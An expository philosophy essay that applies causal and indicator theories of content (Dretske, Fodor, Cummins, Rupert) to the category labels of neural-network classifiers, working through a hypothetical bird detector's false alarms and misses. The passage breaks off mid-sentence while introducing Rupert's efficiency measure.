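# Indicator semantics and the content of an AI system's category labels

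## Labels, detectors and categories

Indicator semantics is a family of philosophical views about how a symbol comes to stand for something in the world. In the simplest version, a symbol denotes whatever reliably triggers it. In another, it denotes whatever its user would recognise as an instance. These views are causal theories of content, which philosophers developed to account for minds. They are hard to apply to learned classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort images or texts into categories, even though the builders can record what triggers the symbols. Classifiers often respond well to the typical members of a category and badly to the rest, which leaves it unclear whether the symbol stands for the typical members, the whole category, or nothing so definite.

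Suppose a neural network that sorts photographs has a state named "bird". Photographs of songbirds almost always activate the state, but photographs of penguins rarely do. Whether the network makes a mistake when a penguin photograph leaves the state inactive depends on whether the state stands for birds or for something like songbirds.

### Three things that people call a label

Part of the difficulty is that people use "label" for the output class, for an internal state and for a researcher's description of that state.

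The output class is the easiest to define. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) follows a common convention and writes a classifier as a function F: X → ℝ^C, which takes an input x from the set X of possible inputs and returns C numbers, one score (a *logit*) for each class. The designers keep a separate list that matches each score to a word, for example the seventeenth score to "bird". The function itself doesn't contain these words, so the designers could change the list without changing the network.

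The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output, and a last step (the classifier head) turns the final layer's activity into the C scores. Somewhere in these layers there may be a single unit, or a pattern across many units, that becomes active when a bird is in the picture and on which the "bird" score depends. In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use "internal state" as a neutral term for anything of this kind, whether or not it represents something. An internal state and an output class need not match. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) recalls a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so the internal state its scores depended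 on tracked snow even though its output classes were named after animals.

A researcher describes a unit in a trained network from outside, by looking at the inputs that activate it most and writing, for example, "birds" beside it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats such a description as an approximation, in words people understand, of the function from inputs to the unit's activation. The description is therefore a hypothesis, and its typical error is to cover inputs that the unit doesn't respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that the inputs that activate a feature show what it does but not what it fails to do. Pictures of robins, finches and sparrows fit "bird", "songbird" and "small bird on a twig" equally well, and looking at more robins won't show whether the unit responds to penguins.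 *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, for image networks, researchers have to test whether a feature matches a human concept rather than assume it does.

The question about the penguin concerns the *label*, meaning the state or output that a system uses to sort things into a category. The designers' word for a label is its name, and the researcher's word is a description of it.

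### Derived and underived meaning

The fact that designers called an output "bird" does not establish that the output, or whatever lies behind it, means bird. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to drawing such conclusions from names in 1976, in a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is likely to mislead himself before anyone else. The same objection applies to "bird", although it is a more modest label than "understand".

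Philosophers call meaning *derived* if it depends on the arrangements or intentions of others, and *underived* if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates derived meaning with the sign "%" and the red octagon at a road junction, which mean what they do because people arranged it. Thoughts seem to be different, since a person could think about percentages, or about who should go first at a crossing, before anyone had agreed on a sign for it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, apply the same distinction to an encyclopedia, which holds information about thousands of things only as a device that people made for their own use. On the intuitive view they describe, loading its text into a computer that answers typed questions does not change this.

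The name of an output class has derived meaning. Suppose a clerical error swaps the words "bird" and "truck" on the designers' list. The network now wrongly labels every photograph of a robin "truck", but its weights and the activations each photograph produces are unchanged. If the internal state represented anything in its own right before the error, it still represents the same thing, so the name cannot have given it that content. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) turns this idea into an experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits. The experiment scrambles the output neurons so that their order gives no clue, then tests whether their connections alone reveal which digit each neuron stands for.

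One may doubt that a machine has any underived meaning to discover. Dennett and Haugeland discuss a vending machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts an American quarter. Occasionally a worthless slug also puts it into that state, or it rejects a good coin. The machine counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, because of the shared intention of the people who designed, own and use it. If it were moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight and size, the same physical state would count as accepting that coin, and the American quarter would be the slug. Believers in underived meaning say that the machine's state does not really mean anything. Dennett and Haugeland think it more promising to deny that mental representations are special in this respect.

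The bird network is only partly like the vending machine. Engineers designed the coin detector, but training produced the network's internal state without anyone planning it. The engineers chose the examples and the rule for scoring answers, and their intentions concerned the output. If they wanted a bird classifier, a low "bird" score for a penguin is a failure by their standard, whatever happens inside the network. That failure does not show that the internal state was mistaken about anything.

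### Content, extension and the detection set

The *content* of a label is what it represents, which determines whether a use of the label is correct or mistaken. Its *extension* is the set of things it is true of. Freiesleben notes that one can define a concept by stating the properties a thing must have for the concept to apply, or by pointing to everything in its extension, as when one explains "metro" by pointing to all the metro systems on earth.

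The *detection set* is the set of things that would set the label off. Membership is a matter of cause and effect, and an engineer can explore it by feeding in more pictures. The detection set of a perfect label would match its extension, but real labels make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* occurs when something outside the category sets the label off, and a *miss* occurs when a member of the category fails to set it off. *Precision* is the share of the label's firings that are caused by members of the category. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the category's members that set the label off. False alarms, misses, precision and recall are all defined relative to a category.

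In psychology, a *prototype* is a summary of the typical features of a category, against which candidates are compared. For birds, these might include feathers, wings, flight, nests and song. According to *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars* (Hampton 2015), a prototype concept refers to everything whose similarity to the prototype exceeds some threshold. The prototype is more abstract than even the most typical bird, because it does not specify details such as the robin's coloured breast. Penguins lack some of the typical features, and bats, which are not birds, have several of them.

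Hampton's account also distinguishes atypical members of a category from non-members. As things become less similar to the prototype, their typicality drops first, and their membership becomes doubtful only near the boundary. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird but still fully a member of the category. A similarity-based detector with too strict a threshold will recognize robins but miss penguins, and if it relies on outline and flight, it will also classify a few bats as birds.

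### A thousand encounters

The following figures are invented, but they give the bird label a definite record. The network meets 1,000 things, of which 200 are birds.

| What the network meets | Number | Label fires | Label silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical birds (robins, sparrows) | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Atypical birds (penguins, ostriches) | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Lookalikes (bats, toy birds) | 100 | 10 | 90 |
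| Other things | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 810 |

For the category "bird", precision is 173/190, or 0.91, because birds cause 171 + 2 = 173 of the 190 firings. There are 200 birds, so recall is 173/200, or 0.865. For the category "typical bird", the same events give a precision of 171/190, or 0.90, and a recall of 171/180, or 0.95.

| Category | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
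|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 17 | 27 | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| Typical bird | 19 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The network's responses are the same in both counts. In the second, the eighteen encounters with penguins and ostriches that did not trigger the label no longer count as misses, and the two atypical birds that did trigger it count as false alarms instead of successes.

The better score does not reveal the content, and an example from Oikarinen and colleagues helps to show why. They imagine six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires for the first three. The right description is "pet". Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", since everything that activates the unit is both, and recall is the same for "pet" and "dog", since every pet activates it, including every dog. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall", because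 they treat the description as a prediction of the firing.) Intersection over union does single out "pet". It is the number of cases in which the unit fires and the description applies, divided by the number in which at least one of the two holds. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

On that measure the bird label scores 173/217, about 0.80, as a detector of birds and 171/199, about 0.86, as a detector of typical birds, so "typical bird" better describes when the label fires. But a description that listed the whole detection set, misfires included, would score a perfect 1, and if that list were the label's content, the label could never be wrong. Goodness of fit is the right test for a researcher who wants to predict when the unit fires, but we cannot use it alone to decide what the label represents, because a label that represents something must be able to misrepresent it.

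### The narrow and the full reading

The label can be read in two ways. On the *narrow reading*, it denotes only the typical birds it covers, which include the robin but not the penguin. On the *full reading*, it denotes all birds, so all 27 of its misses are errors.

The label responds to atypical birds one time in ten, the same rate as for lookalikes. It therefore doesn't distinguish penguins from bats, which is a fair reason for leaving both out of its extension. A defender of the full reading can reply that this argument has no natural stopping place. The label also failed to respond to nine typical birds, perhaps because they were in poor light or half hidden by leaves. If poor performance on penguins narrows the content to typical birds, poor performance in bad light should narrow it again, to typical birds in good light. Each step reclassifies more errors as correct non-responses,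 until the content is the detection set itself. A defender of the narrow reading therefore needs a reason to stop at "typical bird" other than the convenience of the phrase.

It is also possible that nothing in the network, its history or its surroundings makes one reading true and the other false. In that case there would be no correct answer to discover. Baker and colleagues describe how this happens if carrying information about something is enough to represent it. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so by this standard it represents all of them at once. The bird label likewise carries information about both birds and typical birds. To give a definite answer, a theory of representation has to require more than correlation.

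Whether a missed penguin is a mistake depends on which reading is right. If engineers add penguins to the training pictures until the label responds to them, then on the full reading they have corrected an error. On the narrow reading, the label was already correct, and they have changed what it denotes. They may want to make this change even if there was no error to correct.

The choice between the full and narrow readings also affects what a user may infer when the label is absent. Someone who has the whole table needs no theory of content to make that inference. Of the 810 encounters without the label, 27 involve a bird, so the chance that a bird is there is about 3 per cent. Most users have only the word, and they will take its absence to mean "no bird". That is the right translation of a fallible signal on the full reading, but a mistranslation on the narrow one, because there the label's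 absence could mean at most "no typical bird".

Despite the low figure of 3 per cent, a user learns almost nothing from a silent label about whether a penguin or an ostrich is present, because these birds make up 2.0 per cent of all encounters and 2.2 per cent of the silent ones. The figure also depends on the mix of birds. If the network meets 20 typical birds and 180 atypical ones, instead of the reverse, and its response rates stay the same, recall for "bird" drops from 0.865 to 0.185, and the chance that a bird is present when the label is silent rises to about one in six. Recall for "typical bird" stays at 0.95.

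Real networks contain labels of this kind. Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 features of a language model that scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, and found 82 that responded to no more than half of the new texts written to resemble the ones that had activated them. They give the example of a feature for "harmful requests". If it fires for only some harmful requests, its failure to fire is poor evidence that a request is harmless.

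## Indicator semantics and the problem of error

If the content of the bird label is not its whole detection set, we need a way to separate the causes that fix the content from the rest. Several philosophers have looked for one in how instruments work. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, uses "indicator semantics" for theories that model meaning on the relation between a thermometer and the temperature, or between the rings in a stump and the age of the tree. He includes Fred Dretske, Dennis Stampe and Jerry Fodor in this group, along with one strand of Jon Barwise and John Perry's joint work. As Block reads them, these philosophers try to explain meaning by a lawful connection between a symbol and a condition in the world, without using "means", "refers" or "true".

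Block's own theory explains one side of meaning by a symbol's role in reasoning, and it must be combined with a theory of what symbols refer to. He treats indicator semantics as a candidate for that second theory rather than a rival to his own, though he thinks it has serious faults.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern debate to Stampe's 1977 paper, "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation". If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy resembles Trudy just as well, so resemblance can't be what makes it a picture of Judy. It seems to matter instead that Judy stood in front of the camera. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, adds that resemblance runs in both directions and representation does not. For example, two tigers may look exactly alike even though only one of them made a given set of tracks.

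Fodor also finds in Stampe and Dretske the idea that a thing represents whatever one can learn from it, which he quickly dismisses. One can learn about the weather from a barometer, but one can also learn from a storm that the barometer is low, and the storm does not represent the barometer. Similarly, anyone who knows the network well can predict from a robin that the label will fire, but the robin does not represent the label. Later writers pursued the causal idea, on which an effect represents its cause and not the reverse.

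### Dretske's condition

Dretske gave the idea its most exact form in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Jaeger (2004) states the condition, a signal r carries the information that s is F, relative to a receiver's background knowledge k, if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

In the worked example, r is the firing of the label, s is the thing in front of the camera, and F is the property of being a bird. The firing has to guarantee that the thing is a bird, and the receiver must not already know that it is. If the receiver knows that the camera is in an aviary containing only birds, the probability that the thing is a bird is 1 before the label fires, so the firing carries no information about whether it is one.

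When the bird label fires, the probability that a bird is present rises from 0.2 to 0.91. Dretske's condition requires a probability of 1, so the firing does not carry the information that a bird is there.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes thought the demand for a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. One consideration in favour of the demand is that Dretske designed the account chiefly for perceptual knowledge, and a fuel gauge reading that leaves open the possibility of an empty tank is a poor basis for knowing that there is fuel in it. Jaeger stresses that information in this sense is always true, so a gauge can't carry the information that the tank is half full unless the tank is half full.

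Requiring a probability of 1 also avoids two problems that arise with a lower threshold. Suppose 0.95 were enough. If a signal gave two independent conditions, "there is a bird" and "it is raining", a probability of 0.95 each, the probability of both would be about 0.90. That is below the threshold, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost when it is relayed. If each link in a chain of ten is right 95 per cent of the time, the last link may indicate the original condition only about 60 per cent of the time.

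Many later theorists nevertheless relaxed the condition. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, explains why this does not settle what a symbol represents. Suppose a label's content is whatever is most probable when the label fires. Every bird is an animal, so "animal" is at least as probable as "bird", and "physical object" is practically certain. The rule therefore favours the vaguest description. Ryder points out that if we go by the strength of the correlation instead, the best correlates will include the viewing conditions, for example a bird at close range in good light. We also cannot choose a suitable level of reliability for each label separately, because how reliable a judgement can be depends on its subject (temperature is easier to judge than anger), so we would have to know the content first.

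Under the strict condition, a noisy detector carries information only about a long list of alternatives. Ryder describes a thermometer with a small hole in the glass, through which some of the alcohol escapes. A column 3.5 centimetres high would normally go with 10°C, but with a hole of one size it goes with 10.5°C, and with a larger hole, 11°C. The height strictly guarantees only that one of these combinations of temperature and hole size holds, and the full list is very long. Similarly, the bird label guarantees only that there is a bird, or a bat in silhouette, or a toy bird of a certain kind, or something else that could set it off. Every real detector is noisy in some way, so detectors rarely carry strict information about a single simple condition.

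Even a perfect detector would carry too much information, because a firing that guaranteed a bird would also guarantee an animal. As Cummins (1989) summarises it in *Covariance II*, Dretske's answer was to identify the content with the most specific information the state carries, the piece not contained in any other. This rules out "animal", but if only robins and sparrows ever triggered the label, it would also favour "typical bird" over "bird".

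### The crude causal theory

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor starts with a simpler theory, which he calls the crude causal theory and states in order to repair. As Cummins reports it, each occurrence of a symbol denotes its cause, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur. For example, when a robin causes the bird label to fire, that firing denotes that robin, while the label in general expresses whatever property robins, sparrows and its other regular causes have in common.

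A stricter version from Fodor requires that all instances of the property, and only those instances, cause the symbol. Ordinary symbols meet neither condition. Foxes sometimes cause people to think "dog", and most dogs never cause any given person to think anything. Cummins explains that a causal theorist should still want the word "all", because if only some cats caused a symbol, its extension would seem to include only those cats.

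The usual way to soften "all" is to describe what would happen rather than what does. As Cummins puts it, any cat would cause the symbol if it had a "fair chance". In everyday terms, a symbol denotes whatever its user would recognise as an instance. This dispositional version has the advantage of covering robins that the network will never encounter, and it fits how we check what someone means by a word, which is to show them things and ask.

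The dispositional version then depends on what "recognise" means. Ordinarily, something has to be a bird to be recognised as one, so nobody can recognise a bat as a bird. On this reading, the dispositional version correctly puts bats outside the extension. But it does so only because recognising a robin as a bird involves correctly taking it to be a bird, and a system that can do that already has a state with the content "bird", which is what the theory was meant to explain. Weakening "recognise" to "judge to be a bird" doesn't help, because such a judgement has the same content whether it is right or wrong.

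We could replace "recognise" with "would set the symbol off". This removes the circularity and gives engineers something they can test, but it also makes the extension the same as the detection set, so a bat in silhouette counts as a correct instance. The recognition version looked like an advance because "recognise" is ambiguous. It can mean identifying something correctly, which excludes errors by presupposing content, or merely responding to it with the symbol, which presupposes no content and excludes no errors.

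Fodor defended a middle position, arguing that it is enough for some mechanism to link protons reliably to the symbol "proton". The mechanism may work by inference from what a physicist knows, but a theorist, he argued, need only assert that the link exists and can do so without mentioning inference. Cummins regards this as cheating. He compares Fodor to someone who explains temperature by the amount of "caloric" in a thing and who, when asked what caloric is, identifies it without explaining it, by pointing to a pan of water on a stove and saying that caloric is the stuff now increasing in the water.

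The bird network is a better example for Fodor than a physicist is, because its weights and activation rule fully describe how a photograph triggers the label without mentioning inference or knowledge. But this description applies equally to photographs of robins and bats that trigger the label, and it doesn't identify which photographs provide suitable conditions for recognizing a bird.

### The disjunction problem

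Fodor's 1984 paper gave the difficulty about error its best-known form. For the bird label the argument runs as follows.

1. A label denotes everything that reliably sets it off.
2. Bats in silhouette reliably set off the bird label.
3. So the label denotes bats in silhouette as well as birds.
4. A firing is a false alarm only if its cause lies outside what the label denotes.
5. So when a bat in silhouette sets off the label, this is not a false alarm.

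The same steps work for any other cause, and the conclusion is that the label never gives a false alarm. The name "disjunction problem" comes from the third step, where the content changes from "bird" to the disjunction "bird or bat in silhouette".

Lookalikes as a group set off the label only ten times in a hundred, which hardly seems reliable and may be a reason to reject the second premise. Cummins answers that we can always make a connection reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail. If a grey cat once caused the thought "dog", it would do so again in exactly the same circumstances. This is even clearer for a trained network than for a person. If a photograph of a bat sets off the label once, it will do so every time, as long as the weights stay fixed and the computation involves no randomness. Some errors are also systematic however we describe the circumstances, as when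 a person regularly mistakes shrews for mice.

The fourth premise is only a definition of a false alarm, so we must either give up the first premise or accept the conclusion. Fodor argues that the conclusion follows from the causal idea itself. A cause must have happened to have an effect, so if the state of affairs that causes a symbol is also the one that would make it true, the symbol is true whenever it occurs. In 1984 he was prepared to suggest that false belief is in a sense impossible, and that this may be easier to accept than it looks.

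If we accept this for the bird label, the internal state would have no errors of its own. Calling one of its firings a false alarm would only mean that the designers had hoped for something else.

A thought can also have unwanted causes that involve no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which may lead someone to think of a dog. The person hasn't mistaken the question for a dog, but the crude theory would still include such questions in what the thought is about.

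### Bird, image of a bird, or pattern of pixels

Bats and robins are alternative causes of the label, but causes that occur together raise a further difficulty. When a robin sets off the label, light from the robin forms an image on the camera's sensor, the camera turns the image into pixel values, and those values drive the first layer of the network. Each of these helps cause the label to fire, so the label might stand for the bird, a birdlike image, or a certain pattern of pixels. This is the problem of depth, which Ryder calls the distality problem. His example is a fuel gauge, whose needle depends as much on the current in the wire behind the dial as on the petrol in the tank.

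The closer a label's content is to the system's input, the fewer of its firings count as false alarms. A bat in silhouette is not a bird, but it produces a birdlike image, so the label "bird" is correct on the image reading. On the pixel reading, the label is always correct, because it means only that the input is one of the pixel arrays that trigger it. Dretske's condition favours the pixel reading, because a firing gives only a 0.91 probability that a bird is present but, if the hardware is working, guarantees that the input was one of those arrays.

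As Ryder presents it, Fodor replies that no law connects a belief about tubas with patterns of stimulation. Almost any pattern could lead to the belief, including a report in a foreign language the listener understands, and a law can cover tubas but not an endless list of patterns. Ryder notes that this reply works for beliefs, which draw on everything a person knows, but not for hard-wired perception. An image classifier is closer to hard-wired perception. Its input has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range of values, so the arrays that set off its label form an enormous but finite set, determined by the weights.

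Dretske proposed another solution in a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", which Cummins discusses. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this steers them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnets might indicate the field or the direction of oxygen-free water. Dretske imagines a more complex organism that also has a temperature sensor, with an internal switch that responds to either device. The switch tracks neither the field alone nor the temperature alone, and the safe water is what its two sources have in common. One could still say that the switch stands for "a change in the field or in the temperature". Dretske replies that an organism that keeps learning new cues has no fixed list of this kind. This reply doesn't apply to a network whose weights no longer change, because its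 list is fixed.

### Normal and ideal conditions

The oldest repair counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it appears in Stampe's paper under the name "fidelity conditions". A tree adds one ring a year only if the weather is not too bad, so twelve rings mean twelve years given normal weather. Likewise, the bird label would denote whatever sets it off in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way, and bats that set it off at dusk would be false alarms.

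Suppose that poor light or a blocked view explains twelve of the label's seventeen false alarms, and that the other five are toy birds in full sunshine. The repair deals with the twelve, but the only explanation it allows for the five is like the one the Encyclopedia gives for a person who confuses foxes with dogs in good conditions. That person may have no representation of dogs, only one of the wider family that includes both. Our label would then mean "bird or toy bird of that sort". This is not absurd, but it means that a false alarm counts as an error only if better viewing would have prevented it.

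It is also hard to say which conditions are normal without knowing what the label is for. Ryder remarks that good light helps us recognise tubas but prevents us from recognising stars. "Normal" can't just mean "usual" either. Block makes this point against Barwise and Perry, arguing that a sentence's occurrences always match "the fact or something that misleads people into asserting it" at least as well as they match the fact, and that some sentences, such as famous last words, are false more often than not. Dretske proposed counting only the conditions of a learning period.

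Fodor argued that even an agreed list of conditions would not settle what a symbol means. If only dogs set off a symbol in good light, its content could be "dog" or "dog in good light". And if it means "dog" in good light, we still have to explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark, where foxes set it off too.

Block mainly targets Fodor's more ambitious version, which appeals to ideal conditions. Fodor supposed that a thinker has a "belief box", a store of accepted mental sentences. A sentence has the truth condition T if, when the system works as it should and nothing limits what it can find out, the sentence enters the box exactly when T holds. Block thinks this is plausible for things that are too small or too distant to see, because we can imagine the observer closer to them. It fails for the claim that space is curved. Getting closer won't make anyone believe that, because someone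 first has to think of the theory. Block says that imagining a special detector for curved space is like appealing to an omniscient wizard who believes whatever is true.

A similar problem arises with the toy birds in full sunshine. The view is already ideal, so we would have to idealise the network instead. We can imagine a better network that rejects toy birds or, just as easily, one that responds more consistently to everything bird-shaped. Only the category we have in mind determines which of them is the ideal version of the original network.

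Block also objects to Fodor's occasional reliance on evolution to say how the system should work. Natural selection can spread genes that do their bearers no good, and an exact copy of a baby, formed by chance, would grow up to speak meaningfully despite having no evolutionary history. Block's other objection is that electrical and thermal conductivity rise together in a lawful way, so any sentence that enters the belief box when one is rising will also enter it when the other is. The theory therefore gives no way to distinguish "the electrical conductivity is rising" from "the thermal conductivity is rising".

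### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor later gave up on conditions and compared the causal links with each other. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. whenever something else, Y, causes "X"s, this link depends on the link from Xs to "X"s, and not the reverse;
3. the dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

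Foxes make people think "dog" because they look like dogs. If dogs did not have this effect, foxes wouldn't either. But if people learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still have it. The link from foxes depends on the link from dogs but not the reverse, so "dog" means dog, and thinking "dog" in response to a fox is an error. The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs, whose salivation does not mean food even though they salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food.

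Cummins doubts that the asymmetry exists. In his example, shrews cause the symbol "mouse" because they look like mice. This causal chain runs from animal to appearance to symbol, and it can be broken in two places. If we break it between the appearance and the symbol, neither animal causes the symbol, so the dependence is mutual. If we break it between one animal and the appearance, for example because a disease disfigures all the mice, shrews still cause the symbol, so their connection to it doesn't depend on that of mice. To get Fodor's result, we have to make the first kind of break when we ask about mice and the second kind when we ask about shrews. Cummins admits that one could write this into the definition, but he thinks the definition would then no longer explain why the symbol means "mouse".

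Engineers could change a trained network in two ways. They could reduce the weights that connect a winged outline to the bird label, which would stop the network from applying the label to bats, but also to most birds. Or they could retrain it on photographs of bats until it stopped labeling them as birds but still labeled robins correctly. The results would show how the network behaves after each change, but not which change is the right one for deciding what the label meant beforehand.

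Cummins also describes Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and Broomhilda would not recognise a mouse. Her symbol still means "mouse", because she knows that only the right animal will work. Yet she would never have connected the symbol with shrews if it had no connection with mice, and she would never have connected it with mice if she had not practised on shrews. Fodor can reply that only her present dispositions matter, but Cummins calls this reply ad hoc. The story also counts against the recognition version, because Broomhilda has a symbol for something she could not recognise.

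The Stanford Encyclopedia lists other counterexamples. An electrode in the brain could trigger the symbol whether or not dogs can, just as a researcher can set the activation of the bird label by hand. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, each mineral's link to the word "jade" depended on the other's, so neither link was basic. The problem of depth also returns. If all contact with dogs ran through one kind of sensory pattern, the symbol's link to dogs would depend on its link to the pattern, but not the reverse, so the symbol would mean the pattern.

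The most important objection seems to concern the source of the asymmetry. Many things should be able to activate a set of neurons, so why would foxes be able to activate it only because dogs can? The natural answer is that the neurons mean "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, and the theory was supposed to explain the meaning by the dependence. The bird network suggests an answer that does not mention meaning. Training on photographs of birds made the label sensitive to a certain outline, which bats happen to share. But this answer relies on the label's history, which Fodor's third condition excludes.

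### Indicating and representing

Cummins concludes from these failures that what a state represents cannot be a kind of information it carries. Systems often represent things wrongly, and when they do, the representation and the world do not vary together. A causal theorist can say only that the two would vary together under better conditions, which is why causal theorists keep appealing to ideal conditions.

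Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), includes a related distinction between indicating and representing, which Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief*, a commentary on the book. A state indicates a condition if it would not have occurred without that condition, so it cannot indicate wrongly. A state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, which it can fail to do. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and it also represents the temperature because a designer put it there to indicate it.

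A single state usually indicates many things. Stich describes a rat that learns to press a bar for food when a light comes on. The brain state that responds to the light also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that the laboratory has electricity, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. When a bat triggers an AI system's "bird" label, the label does not indicate a bird, because no bird is present. It may still misrepresent the bat as a bird if something other than correlation gives the label that content.

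What a state indicates is not always definite either. Stich imagines birds that learn to avoid the foul-tasting monarch butterfly in a region where the harmless viceroy, which looks the same, is common at one end and absent at the other. Where there are no viceroys, the brain state that makes a bird avoid the butterfly indicates a monarch, but where there are many, it indicates only a monarch or a viceroy. Viceroys become rarer gradually between the two ends, so there is no principled place to draw the line. The same problem would arise for a network that watches for birds along a coast with many bats at one end and none at the other, even if every camera ran an identical copy.

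## When the detector misses members of the category

The disjunction problem is about false alarms. Penguins raise the opposite problem, because they are birds but the label usually doesn't fire for them. Causal theories treat these two kinds of error very differently. On Dretske's condition, a firing carries the information that a bird is present only if the firing makes it certain that one is. A single false alarm violates this condition, but a miss can't, because the condition applies only when the label fires.

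Suppose engineers make the bird label stricter, until it fires for 120 of the 180 typical birds, all of them songbirds, and for nothing else. Its precision for "bird" is now 1, and its recall is 0.6 (120/200). Whenever it fires, the thing in front of the camera is certain to be a songbird, and therefore a bird and an animal, so the firing carries all three pieces of information. This would be true even if the label responded to only one songbird in a hundred.

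Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, borrows the philosopher Hartry Field's names for two kinds of reliability. For a detector, "head-to-world correlation" amounts to precision and "world-to-head correlation" amounts to recall. Dretske's condition requires perfect precision but sets no minimum for recall.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Rupert discusses, argued that animals usually have to trade precision against recall, and that the best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If prey is scarce and a mistaken attack does no harm, an animal should accept false alarms so that it misses no prey. If some things that look like prey would eat the animal, it should accept misses. Rupert elaborates a case in which mating with the wrong species is very harmful to females, but suitable males are so common that females can overlook nine in ten. Their symbol for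 a suitable male has a recall of 0.1, yet nobody would conclude that it stands for only a tenth of the suitable males.

That case is easy because nothing in it distinguishes the overlooked males from the others. The bird label, by contrast, misses 5 per cent of typical birds and 90 per cent of atypical ones. This pattern, rather than the number of misses, makes "typical bird" a serious candidate for what the label denotes.

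### The most specific information

Under Dretske's rule, a label's content is the most specific information it carries. For the strict label, this favours "bird" over "animal", and then "songbird" over "bird". On this narrow reading, leaving penguins unlabelled is not an error.

Let D be the detection set and F any category. When the label fires, its cause belongs to D, so the firing guarantees an F exactly when every member of D is an F. The label therefore carries information about every category that contains all of D, and the smallest such category is D itself. If the strict label responds only to songbirds that face sideways in good light, the most specific information it carries is that one of these is present. The other sixty songbirds then fall outside its extension, just as the penguins did. Dretske's condition had already excluded false alarms, and the rule now excludes misses,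 so the label can't make either kind of error.

One could stop the slide by limiting which categories may compete. The rule gives the narrow reading if the candidates include "songbird", and the full one if they are only "bird" and "animal". But the label's firings don't determine which candidates to allow, which may be why Dretske turned to the period in which a system learns.

### If birds stopped looking like birds

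Under Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, a symbol's content is fixed by the basic causal link on which its other links depend. The theory does not require high precision. A missed bird doesn't count against reading the label as "bird", because the theory compares only things that do cause the symbol. If the link from birds is the basic one, the label's extension includes every bird, and all 27 misses are errors.

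To find out whether the link from birds to the label is basic, we have to separate being a bird from looking like a typical one. If all birds came to look like penguins while the network stayed the same, birds would rarely set off the label, but toy robins and bats in silhouette would set it off as often as before. If the typical look no longer affected the label, robins and sparrows would stop setting it off too. The link from birds therefore depends on the link from the typical look, but not the reverse. By Fodor's test, the label means something like "thing that looks like a typical bird".

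This excludes most penguins and includes toy robins, so it is narrower than "bird" in one way and wider in another. The ten lookalikes that triggered the label presumably had the look, so the label was correct for them. It was correct for the two atypical birds for the same reason, and it was also correct that the other eighteen did not trigger it.

Fodor might avoid this answer if birds could set off the label in many different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a symbol for dogs that responds to several doggish looks and sounds. If we cut the link from one look, dogs can still cause the symbol by barking, so the link from dogs doesn't depend on any single pattern. But the links from the patterns don't depend on the link from dogs either, because the old patterns would still cause the symbol if dogs changed both their looks and their bark. No link is then basic, so the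 theory assigns the symbol no meaning. The same would be true of a network that recognised birds by sight, song and written description, but a classifier that relies on one visual cue would still have the typical look as its basic cause.

Fodor could also insist that robins trigger the label because they are birds. He argues similarly that cows on dark nights have a lawful connection with the symbol "horse" because people sometimes mistake them, as cows on dark nights, for horses. Rupert doubts that the phrase "as cows on dark nights" adds anything, and asks why such a law would operate so rarely. The argument looks even weaker for an image classifier. Its calculations start from pixel values, and being a bird affects these only through how the bird looks.

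### The most efficient cause

Rupert's own theory counts actual events and does without laws. It concerns natural kinds, by which he means any kinds that sciences other than those of thought and meaning find useful, such as gold or tigers. A mental symbol has as its extension the members of whichever natural kind are most efficient at causing it. Rupert measures efficiency by a ratio, the success rate of a kind K for a symbol t in a subject S at a time m:

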